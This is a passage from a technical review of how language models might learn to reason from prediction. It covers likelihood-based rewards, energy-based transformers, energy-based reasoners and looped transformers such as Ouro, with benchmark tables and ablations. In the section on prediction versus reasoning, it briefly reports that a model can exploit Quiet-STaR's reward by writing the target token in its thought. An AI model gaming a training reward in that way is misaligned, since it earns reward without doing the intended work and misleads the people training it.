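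On short mathematical answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that all the likelihood rewards worked about as well as checking the answer. Their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH also show how weakly perplexity and accuracy can be related:

| Training | Correct answers | Perplexity on reference answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 67.3 |
| Imitating the answers, without thinking | 14.4% | 2.6 |
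| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 13.9 |
| Whole-answer probability | 44.2% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 2.2 |

Training by imitation made the reference answers far easier to predict, but the model solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Training with a right-or-wrong reward had nearly the opposite effect, because that reward penalizes all wrong answers equally, however confident the model is. If the probability of a right answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, accuracy hardly changes, but the answer's log-probability falls by 4.6.

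These accuracies were measured by always choosing the most likely next token of the answer. With ordinary sampling, log-probability training scored 34.7% and training with the right-or-wrong reward scored 41.4%. Log-probability training probably scored lower because it spreads more probability over other plausible answers.

### What happens with long answers

The probability of the whole answer becomes useless as a reward when answers are long. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. A thought that raises each token's probability to 0.91 makes the answer nine times as likely, but the reward rises by less than one hundred-millionth. The log-probability rises by 2.2, which is easy to learn from.

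Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general requests. The models learned almost nothing about proofs when the reward was the probability of the whole answer. Log-probability did better, but only by removing the thinking. On proofs, Llama's average chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the model's perplexity fell from 3.62 to 3.04, the same as imitation without thinking. Log-probability training also matched imitation on Alpaca, again with hardly any thinking.

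Longer chains of thought were initially associated with lower log-probability for the reference answer, which may explain why training began to shorten them. Penalising short chains kept them long but made the results worse. A model may also be able to do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, leaving less for a separate chain of thought to add. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that in an earlier study, a related reward called JEPO beat imitation on long answers after training for about ten times as long.

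Perplexity is also a poor measure of a long answer's quality. A model that predicts the reference proof well can assign a very low probability to a valid proof that uses a different approach. These experiments therefore show that thinking did not help the models predict the reference proof, but they don't show whether it would have helped them write a correct one. Native Reasoning Training does not resolve this either, because its evaluation mainly used questions with short or checkable answers.

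### What the models had already learned

Gladstone and colleagues asked for thinking that develops with no supervision from people, rewards or other models. The methods that learn from running text differ in how close they come:

| Method | Starting model | Text it learned from | Help beyond that text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zelikman and colleagues | Mistral 7B, base | Web pages | None in the reward |
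| Dong and colleagues | 14B model trained on R1's solutions | Contest problems and solutions | R1's reasoning, and a small model to select tokens |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Qwen3 base models and a Nemotron checkpoint | Web text, papers, textbooks and reasoning data | None in the reward |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama base models | Web text and selected questions with answers | Instruction data and a judge |
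| Tan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, base | Pretraining text with added thoughts | A stronger model to write thoughts and judge |

The text can also contain supervision. If a document reads "17 × 24 = 408", rewarding a model for predicting "408" is the same as using an answer key. The contest solutions Dong and colleagues use contain many such answers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP works on general web text, but they say the collection includes question-answer pairs. Their result on academic papers, where RLP raised the average from 34.2% to 41.7%, is better evidence for learning from ordinary prose.

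Even this gain may depend on examples of worked reasoning in the base model's earlier training data. The RLP experiments did not vary the amount of these examples. Tan and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B for their main experiments because it had not been through mid-training, a later stage of pretraining that often adds such examples.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning data in pretraining and tested the models before any reinforcement learning. More reasoning data raised both accuracy and coverage, but the models had difficulty combining learned patterns in new ways. On two tests of transfer to larger puzzles, even the model trained on the most reasoning data reached a pass@16 of only 2.34% and 0.75%.

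*REER-PT* (2026) adds written reasoning to pretraining text only where it makes the actual continuation easier to predict. It compares two otherwise identical 680-million-parameter models, one trained on the original text and the other on the expanded text. The model trained on the expanded text scored higher on several benchmarks, by up to 2.07 points. This method moves the computation used for reasoning from training to data preparation.

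Ordinary pretraining also matters, even when the text contains no written reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on synthetic reasoning, and finally with rewards for solving chess puzzles. Models that predicted the games better after pretraining usually performed better after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster during it. Better prediction can therefore prepare a model to reason, although the models in this experiment still needed examples of reasoning and a verifier.

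### Why good prediction can differ from correct reasoning

Rewarding prediction reinforces whatever the text says, including its mistakes. Suppose a web page wrongly gives 17 × 24 as 398. A thought that works out 408 might lower the probability of "398" from 0.05 to 0.01, and so receive an RLP reward of ln 0.2, or −1.61. A thought that repeats the page's mistake gets a positive reward. As with wrong votes, unrelated mistakes may largely cancel out over a large batch, but common misconceptions would not.

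Correct text can also be a misleading training signal, because most sentences have several good continuations. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) therefore calls next-token prediction a "pseudo-reward". In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the model reasons about whether "examples" or "steps" is more likely to follow "we can go over some". This takes some thought, but it teaches the model about the habits of textbook authors rather than mathematics. Judging whole sentences by their meaning reduces this problem but requires another model as a judge.

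A thought can also improve a prediction without containing any reasoning. Dong and colleagues warn that a model can exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by writing the target token in its thought. The model cannot see that token in advance, so it has to guess. Rewarding correct guesses teaches the model to predict the token, which ordinary pretraining already does with much less computation.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that, in principle, thoughts give no advantage to a model that already predicts text perfectly. They help real models because some predictions take more computation than a single pass through the network provides. Learning to predict text can teach a model to reason when the next words depend on a calculation or proof that the writer got right.

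## Energy-based transformers

Gladstone and colleagues propose a way for models to learn to think from prediction, without written thoughts or rewards. Their energy-based transformer (EBT) starts each prediction with a random guess, scores how well it fits the context, and repeatedly adjusts it to improve the score. The model learns to do this from pretraining alone. They released the paper in July 2025, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, chose it for an oral presentation in 2026.

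The score is called an energy, and lower is better. In a tutorial on such models, Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define the probability of an output y in a context x as

p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x),

where E is the energy and Z(x) adds up exp(−E) over every possible output. If two candidates have energies of 1 and 3, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. This comparison doesn't require Z, which is usually impossible to compute. But an energy function only rates outputs, so a separate search has to find one with low energy, and that makes inference much more expensive.

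The definition is very broad. Dai and Du describe picking among samples, searching through partial solutions and refining a single candidate as different ways to minimise an energy. A reward model is an energy with its sign reversed, and the power distribution has the energy −α log p(x). So knowing that a score is an energy gives little indication of whether it is a good guide to correct answers. That depends on what the model learned the score from, which for an EBT is unlabelled text, images or video.

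### Going downhill from a random guess

Suppose the prediction is a single number y, and for the current context the model's energy is E = (y − 3)²/2. The slope of this curve at any point is y − 3. Each step moves the guess against the slope:

new y = y − (step size) × slope.

With a step size of 0.5 and a starting guess of 0, the first steps are:

| Steps taken | Guess | Energy | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
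| 0 | 0 | 4.50 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.13 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.28 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.07 | −0.38 |

Each step halves the distance to the minimum at 3. The model can stop when the energy hardly changes, so it can in principle spend more steps on hard predictions than on easy ones. The step size has to suit the energy landscape. With a step size of 2.5, the guess would jump from 0 to 7.5 and then to −3.75, getting further from 3 each time.

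For text, the guess is a probability for every token that could come next. Gladstone and colleagues use a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so the model starts with 50,277 random numbers and converts them to probabilities. The transformer takes these and the context as input and outputs one number, the energy. Each step then shifts probability between tokens in the direction that lowers the energy fastest.

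A real energy landscape can have several low points, and the descent may end in a poor one. The model can start from several random guesses, run the descent from each, and keep the result with the lowest energy. Gladstone and colleagues call this self-verification. It is a form of best-of-N in which the model chooses among candidates for every token instead of among whole answers, and the same network produces and scores the candidates.

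### Training through the descent

In training, the model starts with a random guess at the next token and takes a few downhill steps to refine it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the final guess gives to the true token, as is usual in language modelling. The training algorithm then works backwards through the steps to find how each parameter affected the final guess, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

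In the example, let m be the position of the energy's minimum, which training can move. Starting from 0, three steps of size 0.5 end at 0.875m, which is about 2.63 when m is 3. If the true answer is 4, this final guess is too low. Raising m by 1 would raise the guess by 0.875, so training increases m.

This calculation involves second derivatives because the slope that moves the guess is already a derivative of the energy, and training requires calculating how that slope changes when the parameters change. The algorithm computes only the product of the table of second derivatives with a single list of numbers, which takes about as much work as computing an ordinary gradient. The complete table would be far too large to compute for a neural network.

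EBTs still take considerable computation to train. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that ordinary training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. One EBT step needs a second backward pass, which brings the total to 10. The network also has to process a candidate prediction alongside each token of the text, which doubles this to 20. Two steps per prediction therefore take 40 operations, about 6.7 times as many as ordinary training. Long chains of steps also make training unstable, and Gladstone and colleagues could not train with more than two or three steps.

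The loss depends only on the final guess and never directly compares the energies of two finished guesses. An EBT may therefore learn that lowering a guess's energy leads towards good predictions without learning that the lowest-energy guess among several finished ones is the best. Choosing between guesses by energy therefore needs to be tested.

### Making extra steps useful

Training with a fixed number of steps can put the energy minimum in the wrong place. In the example, if the minimum is at 4.57, the guess after three steps is exactly 4, the correct answer. The training loss is then zero, but a fourth step moves the guess to 4.29 and a fifth to 4.43, so taking more steps makes the prediction worse. If the number and size of the steps vary during training, the model has to put the minimum near the correct answer and reach it quickly.

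Gladstone and colleagues use three techniques to shape the landscape:

- They randomise the step size and the number of steps.
- They add random noise to each step, known as Langevin dynamics, so that the model learns about regions away from the direct path.
- They store earlier guesses in a replay buffer and resume the descent from them, which imitates a longer descent than the two or three steps they can train through.

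To find out which techniques mattered, they removed them one at a time and tested the models on Dyck Languages, a task about matching brackets. The table shows the percentage improvement in perplexity from extra computation:

| Version | More steps | More steps, then lowest energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All techniques | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Without random step sizes | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
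| Without noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without the replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Random step sizes were essential, as the example suggests. The evidence for the other two techniques is much weaker. Without noise, extra steps on a single guess improved perplexity by 17.2%, nearly as much as the full method, which follows several guesses and chooses among them. Most of the benefit on this task therefore did not require self-verification.

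### Results on text

The claim that EBTs scale up to 35% faster refers to how steeply prediction error falls as a training resource grows, not to training time. Gladstone and colleagues compared EBTs with Transformer++, a standard design based on Meta's Llama 2, while varying several quantities. The EBTs' advantage was large for data, batch size and depth. According to a summary of the paper's conference version, it was only about 9% for parameters and for total computation. Computation is the more important comparison because each EBT step requires much more of it.

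The largest EBTs had about 800 million parameters. In the longest test of data scaling, an EBT with about 49 million parameters trained on roughly 131 billion tokens and still improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer. Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to overtake standard transformers at about 1,000 times the scale of their experiments, in both data and model size. That is a very long extrapolation, and they warn that small differences in set-up can change scaling trends.

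The scaling experiments mostly used a variant without the three landscape techniques, while the thinking experiments used a variant with all three. The second variant starts with a higher loss but appears to improve at least as fast. The 35% figure and the 29% figure below therefore mostly apply to different models.

To test thinking, Gladstone and colleagues gave the models extra computation on four kinds of text that differed from the training data. The EBT's perplexity fell by up to 29%. A 29% reduction would lower a perplexity of 100 to 71, equivalent to making each true token about 1.4 times as likely. Transformer++ did not improve at all, and the preprint describes the EBT's gain as 29% more than that of Transformer++. The abstract of the final version keeps both headline numbers, "up to 35%" and "up to 29%".

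Extra computation helped more on text that was less like the training data. Gladstone and colleagues compare this to how people think harder about unfamiliar problems. A simpler explanation may be that unfamiliar text starts with a higher perplexity, which leaves more room for improvement. The trend is also based on only five datasets.

On Dyck Languages, but not on the other tasks, self-verification improved as training progressed. Choosing the lowest-energy of five guesses reduced perplexity by 4–8% early in training and by 10–14% later. On ordinary text, choosing among ten guesses early in training was sometimes worse than choosing among two, probably for the same reason that best-of-N can get worse with a flawed scorer. More training reduced this problem.

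Gladstone and colleagues also compared an EBT with a Transformer++ trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The table shows perplexity, so lower is better:

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining data | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary Math QA | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Dyck Languages | 131.5 | 125.3 |

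The EBT did worse on the pretraining data but better on three of the four tasks. Usually, a model that predicts its pretraining data better also does better on other text. The result could mean, as Gladstone and colleagues propose, that learning to score predictions generalises better than learning to produce them. But the EBT used more computation than the model it was compared with. The experiments also used a single random seed throughout, so it is hard to know how much the differences would vary between runs.

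These were also tiny models. The description of the experiment gives a size of about 6 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that represent each token. (A table of settings lists a larger size, about 49 million, but the learning rate beside it belongs to the smaller one.)

### Images and video

Gladstone and colleagues trained models to predict the next frame of short video clips, with each frame compressed by an existing encoder. The EBT had a higher loss than Transformer++ at the smaller sizes, but its loss fell more than 33% faster as the models grew.

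In one clip, the energy was high while the frame was nearly empty, fell when someone put a blue garment into view, and rose again when it was removed. Without any labels for uncertainty, the model had evidently learned something about which moments were predictable. But the video experiments did not test whether more steps improve the predicted frame, so the evidence that thinking helps comes only from text and still images.

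For still images, Gladstone and colleagues tested how well the EBT removed noise from photographs compared with a diffusion transformer, which removes noise in many small steps. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better. At the noise level used in training, the EBT scored 27.25 and the diffusion model 26.58. At twice that level, the scores were 23.29 and 19.56, and the EBT's average squared error was less than half the diffusion model's.

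The EBT used 3 forward passes where the diffusion model used 300, which is the basis for the claim of 99% fewer passes. Each EBT pass also needs a backward pass to find the slope. By the paper's estimates, this roughly triples the computation per pass, so the total reduction in computation is closer to 97%.

Gladstone and colleagues then tested whether the EBT and the diffusion model had learned features that could identify what a picture showed. A simple classifier using the EBT's features chose the correct category from 1,000 options 5.32% of the time, compared with 0.31% using the diffusion model's features. Although the EBT's features made the classifier about 17 times as accurate, both results are very poor.

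The EBT did badly when one request had many good answers. Trained on captioned photographs, it produced blurry images for captions such as one about a giraffe with a long neck, which could fit hundreds of different pictures. Averaging the possible answers can cause this blur. If the true answer is 1 half the time and 5 the other half, the single guess with the lowest average squared error is 3, which is never right. Video has the same problem because a scene can often continue in several very different ways, but text largely avoids it because a guess can divide its probability between several tokens.

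### Why diffusion models need an outside verifier

A diffusion model also starts from noise and improves its output step by step, so it can use more computation on one prediction. Gladstone and colleagues, citing Ma and colleagues (2025), say that these models typically stop benefiting once they take more denoising steps than they did in training. A developer can improve the output further by generating several candidates and searching for the best one, but this requires a separate model to score them.

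The difference comes from what each model outputs. A diffusion model estimates the direction in which to change an image. An EBT outputs an energy score for the image and computes the direction from that score's gradient, so it can compare two finished images directly. Diffusion models also imply a probability for each image, but estimating it takes many steps, and the estimates are too rough to compare images reliably.

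A search can also exploit a separate scorer's mistakes. Gladstone and colleagues argue that combining the generator and the scorer in one network reduces this risk, and their argument gets some support from the fact that self-verification improves with training. But a separate scorer can also add information the generator lacks, such as which images people prefer. An EBT can rank images only by what it learned from its training data.

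### How far the answer "yes" goes

Gladstone and colleagues argue that unsupervised learning alone can produce System 2 thinking. Their case for learning without supervision is cleaner than that of any method that rewards thoughts about ordinary text, because they trained their models from scratch, with no reward, no judge and no stronger model to supply examples of reasoning. Their experiments show that such a model can learn to improve its predictions by computing for longer.

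That result is much weaker than learning to reason. The models were too small to benefit from chain of thought or to reach useful accuracy on many of the tests, so Gladstone and colleagues measured perplexity instead. Experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues showed that perplexity and accuracy can diverge widely, so a lower perplexity on GSM8K does not mean the model could solve any of the problems. Gladstone and colleagues expect chain of thought to help EBTs and ordinary transformers equally, but nobody can test that on models this small.

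The comparison with Transformer++ also makes the 29% look more decisive than it is. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it could not have gained from extra passes. A more informative comparison would match the EBT's total computation with a standard transformer that was larger or trained for longer, or would use a recurrent network that can also take extra steps on one token.

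I think the most important limitation is that the energy, like the rewards for predicting text, reflects how well a prediction fits the data, including the data's mistakes. Suppose many people wrongly complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". A prediction that gives Sydney a 30% probability may be an excellent forecast of the next word, in which case it should have a low energy. The model would then have verified a forecast of what people write without verifying that Canberra is the capital.

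The energies Gladstone and colleagues show for individual words fit this interpretation. Words such as "the" and "but" quickly reached low energies, while "fox" and "problem" stayed high. The model had learned which words are hard to predict, but such words can still be correct.

A useful kind of verification could still emerge at larger scale, since extra steps might help a model complete a calculation on which the next token depends. Further training alone cannot turn existing language models into EBTs, so testing this would require expensive pretraining from scratch. In *Energy-Based Transformers*, Rudraraju (2026) noted that ten months after the preprint, no independent laboratory had published a replication.

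### Later energy-based models

*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to existing language models, with a small change to the standard GPT architecture that turns its processing of tokens into movement across an energy landscape. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this movement is gradient descent, though the models that meet those conditions are not necessarily the best ones. This suggests that strictly following an energy downhill may not be what makes a model good. They report good performance on Shakespeare's text, nested list operations, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

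The most impressive results so far come from *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, November 2026). The model applies the energy to its internal state instead of to the prediction. It starts with a random state, moves it downhill in energy for many steps, and decodes an answer from it. Training backpropagates through only the last 7 steps of each segment of up to 21, which allows far longer descents during training than an EBT could take.

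On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard 9-by-9 puzzles, an energy-based model with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.4% of 422,786 test puzzles with one attempt each. Choosing the lowest-energy result of five attempts raised this to 99.9%. The closest competitor, a recurrent model called EqR, had reached 99.8% with 128 attempts. At comparable accuracy, the energy-based model used up to 345 times less computation when answering, partly because it stopped each descent once the slope was nearly flat.

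The objection about perplexity doesn't apply to these experiments, because they measure exact solutions. The model solves more problems when it computes for longer, and it keeps improving well beyond the number of steps used in training. Choosing the lowest-energy attempt worked almost as well as choosing with the answer key, so the model's energy is also a good verifier. The advantage was much smaller on harder mazes, where the model solved 87.4% with one attempt, compared with 87.0% for the best earlier model. That difference is well within the variation between training runs.

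But Chen and colleagues did not get these results from unsupervised pretraining. The model learned from 1,000 Sudoku puzzles with their solutions, each rearranged in 1,000 ways that kept it valid. One part of the loss also used correctness directly. It measures how much the internal state is still changing, as a fraction r of its size, and converts this to a score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp((r − 0.25)/0.05)).

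A state that changes by 5% per step scores 0.98, and one that changes by 45% scores 0.02. Training pushes the score towards 1 if the decoded answer is right and towards 0 if it is wrong, so the model learns from labelled solutions to settle on right answers and keep moving away from wrong ones.

The effect of this training shows up clearly when Chen and colleagues remove parts of the method. The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, with the model itself choosing among the five attempts:

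| Version | One attempt | Five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic energy-based model | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| Direct updates instead of energy descent | 60.05% | 76.59% |
| No penalty for settling on wrong answers | 45.32% | 63.12% |

Replacing energy descent with direct updates to the state lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points. The real advantage of energy descent is probably smaller, because the version with direct updates kept the rest of a training method designed for energy descent. TRM, an earlier recurrent model that also updates its state directly, scored 87.4% with a method designed for it. Removing the part of the loss that depends on correctness lowered accuracy even more. Accuracy recovered to 92.42% when that part was replaced with a separate network that learned when to stop, but this network also learns from the correct answers.

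Chen and colleagues also improved results on problems with many correct answers, which the original EBT tended to blur together. In the N-Queens puzzle, a player places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The model runs two descents for each puzzle, and training compares the better result with the known solution it most resembles. On 8-by-8 boards, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 65.4% to 100%. On 10-by-10 boards, 20 attempts found 92.0% of the distinct solutions they could have found, compared with 57.5% for the best earlier model. This training also requires valid solutions for comparison.

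The maze experiments show how easily an energy function can favour wrong answers. The model's energy is a sum over the squares of the maze. In the first version, squares on the path contributed negative amounts, so longer detours had lower energies than the shortest path, which was the correct answer. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every square's contribution to be positive, after which the model learned to assign higher energy to squares on the path than to open ones. They could recognise the fault because they already knew what a correct answer looked like.

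## Networks that reuse their layers to compute for longer

An energy-based model runs the same network repeatedly, adjusting its prediction to lower the energy. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, passes its internal state through the same layers several times before each output, without computing an energy. It can learn any update that improves its predictions, but it does not produce a score for comparing finished predictions.

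### A task that needs many steps in order

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a text gives 1,024 instructions for rearranging them. Applying the instructions one at a time takes 1,024 steps. A faster method merges neighbouring instructions in pairs, leaving 512, then 256, and after ten rounds only one. The merges within a round can all happen at once, but each round depends on the results of the previous one.

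A transformer works in a similar way. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run in order and there is a fixed number of them. A long enough list of instructions needs more rounds than the network has layers. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, a transformer of fixed depth that has to answer immediately can't track the cups through lists of every length.

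Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. If it grows only as log n, the model gains little. With about n steps, the model can track the cups by writing down their order after each instruction. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network.

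Repeating layers also removes the limit and takes fewer sequential steps. In a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct a transformer that tracks the cups through n instructions by looping a block of 8 layers about log₂ n times and then running 9 more layers. For 1,024 instructions, it uses 10 loops and 89 layers in total.

A looped network can also determine whether a chain of flights connects two airports. It first records which airports have a direct flight between them. Each loop then doubles the length of the routes it can find by checking whether two routes already found meet at a common airport. For 128 airports, this takes 7 loops and 32 layers. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n airports, or about 2.1 million for 128, so it saves time by doing a large amount of work in parallel.

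Under similar conjectures, a polynomial number of written steps can solve some problems that log n loops cannot, such as systems of linear equations.

### What training finds

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge in the 2023 paper. In the 2025 paper, they trained ordinary transformers, without loops, on 100 million sequences of a task like the one with the cups, and measured the longest sequence the best models could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, while doubling the width of a 6-layer network let it follow only about 7 more instructions. Training did find solutions that made good use of depth, though the models were shown the correct arrangement after every instruction during training.

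In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained networks that repeat their layers. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, a network with one layer scored 0%. Looping that layer 12 times raised the score to 99.6%, almost matching the 100% of a network with 12 separate layers.

They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. A 12-layer model looped twice, or a 4-layer model looped six times, does about as much computation per token as a 24-layer model but has far fewer parameters. In the table, "simple reasoning" covers short tasks such as working out *d* from "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b".

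| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

The looped models predicted text less well than the 24-layer model and recalled fewer facts, but they did better at simple reasoning. This is another case where perplexity is a poor guide to reasoning. Their advantage in mathematics is less convincing, because three other looped versions scored between 28.3% and 29.8%, about the same as the 24-layer model.

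Each of these models used the same number of loops in training and testing. Their results show that depth can partly replace parameters, but not that a user can improve an answer by adding loops.

### One pass through a looped model

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, designed a model whose number of loops can change after training. It produces each token in four stages:

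1. **Encode.** Two layers turn the text so far into an internal representation, e.
2. **Loop.** The model starts from a random state s₀ and repeatedly computes sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), where R is a block of four layers. Because e enters at every loop, the model does not lose track of the text.
3. **Stop.** The user can fix the number of loops. Alternatively, the model can compare its next-token probabilities after successive loops and stop once the KL divergence between them falls below 0.0005.
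4. **Decode.** Two more layers turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

The model has only eight layers, but with 32 loops the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep.

Training uses the ordinary next-token loss and a random number of loops, averaging 32. Backpropagation runs through only the last eight loops, which limits memory use.

A network built with loops may not learn to use them. Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train the full-size model. In the first, the model's internal state became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state it received from the previous loop, so its perplexity was the same with 32 loops as with one.

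### Gains from more loops

The successful model had 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%:

| Loops | ARC Easy (school science) | ARC Challenge (harder science) | MMLU (broad exams) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
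| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 0% with one loop to 42.1% with 32. One loop is a very weak baseline, because the model had almost never trained that way. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that always ran the shared block only once. After 180 billion tokens, this version scored 2.2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 10.2%. This comparison is a fairer test of what the loops add, but the looped model still used far more computation.

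The model benefited from more loops when it had more information to work with. On ARC Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, but kept improving up to about 32 loops when it contained 25 to 50 examples. Under the automatic stopping rule, the model used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of loops is not a simple measure of difficulty.

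Geiping and colleagues trained the model on a mixture heavy in code and mathematics, with instruction data added, so it did not learn purely from unlabelled prose either. They lacked the resources to test how much this mixture contributed.

Looping saves parameters rather than computation. Training this model took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) warns that with a fixed training budget, adding parameters can work better than looping, and proposes a training recipe meant to change that.

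### Ouro and its four loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained on nearly ten times as much text, 7.7 trillion tokens. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and repeat their whole stack of layers up to four times. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops but cut the number because training became unstable.

After each loop, a small added network called an exit gate outputs the probability of stopping there if the model has not already stopped. Suppose it outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops. The overall probability of stopping after the first is 0.2, after the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and after the third 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, which leaves 0.2 for the fourth. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops once the running total of these overall probabilities reaches it. With a threshold of 0.7,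 the model stops after the third loop, when the total is 0.8.

The pretraining loss is the average prediction error across the loops, weighted by these probabilities. An extra term rewards spreading the probability across loops, because the gate would otherwise learn to always use the last one. A further stage trains only the gate, teaching it to continue if the latest loop reduced the prediction error by more than a small amount. With the trained gate, the model scored about 66% on MMLU using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% when it always used all four.

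The next table shows how the 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy changed with the number of loops. The MMLU scores come from the base model, and the other two columns come from Ouro-Thinking, a version also trained to write chains of thought.

| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
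| 4 | 74.6% | 76.4% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% | 39.0% |

Ouro got worse when it ran for more than the four loops used for most of its training. The decline was small on MMLU but severe on contest problems, possibly because the effects of slightly worse predictions add up over a long chain of thought. The smaller Ouro-Thinking model declined less, from 72.3% on OlympiadBench with five loops to 66.8% with eight.

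Geiping and colleagues' model could run for longer, and a version with averaged weights scored 47.2% on GSM8K with 64 loops. But the number of loops was random during training and would have exceeded 64 in about 5% of steps, so 64 loops was within the training range. Random step sizes were similarly important for energy-based transformers. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit of extra loops in such models as unreliable.

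### How much of Ouro's performance comes from looping

The smaller Ouro base model scored 82.4% on MATH500, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, which has almost three times as many parameters. But with four loops, Ouro uses about as much computation as a model with 5 billion parameters, so its main advantage is that its weights take up less memory.

The two models also had different training data. The last stage of Ouro's base training included 90 billion tokens of questions with answers, some with worked reasoning. The Qwen score is also uncertain, because Li et al. and Zhang et al. got results more than 30 points apart for the same model.

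Controlled experiments on small networks give better evidence about the effect of looping. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to memorise invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. They also trained networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a 3-layer network scored 11.0% without loops and 92.2% when looped four times. A 12-layer network without loops, which does the same amount of computation as the looped network, scored 34.8%. Looping therefore seems to help a model combine knowledge but not store more of it.

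Ouro-Thinking relied much more heavily on supervision, learning from about 8.3 million examples, mostly of mathematics and code. Zhu and colleagues then tried RLVR, but it produced no significant improvement. They suggest that small models had little left to gain after so much imitation. RLVR was also technically difficult because the software that generates rollouts quickly is designed for models that send every token through the same number of layers. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether looped models need rewards.

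### Small networks that solve puzzles

In 2025, two much smaller recurrent networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), attracted attention by solving hard puzzles. Both repeatedly revise an internal state and a draft answer. HRM uses two modules that update at different rates, while TRM uses a single tiny network. Chen and colleagues' energy-based model later outperformed TRM on Sudoku-Extreme.

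Both networks train on puzzles with their solutions, so they learn every revision with supervision from the correct answer. They are evidence that looped networks can learn a search procedure from few examples, but not that such networks can learn one from unlabelled data.

It is also unclear how much the networks' designs contribute to their scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, found that HRM did nearly as well when an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced its two modules. Much of the score came from repeatedly refining the answer during training and from training on the demonstration examples that accompany the test puzzles.

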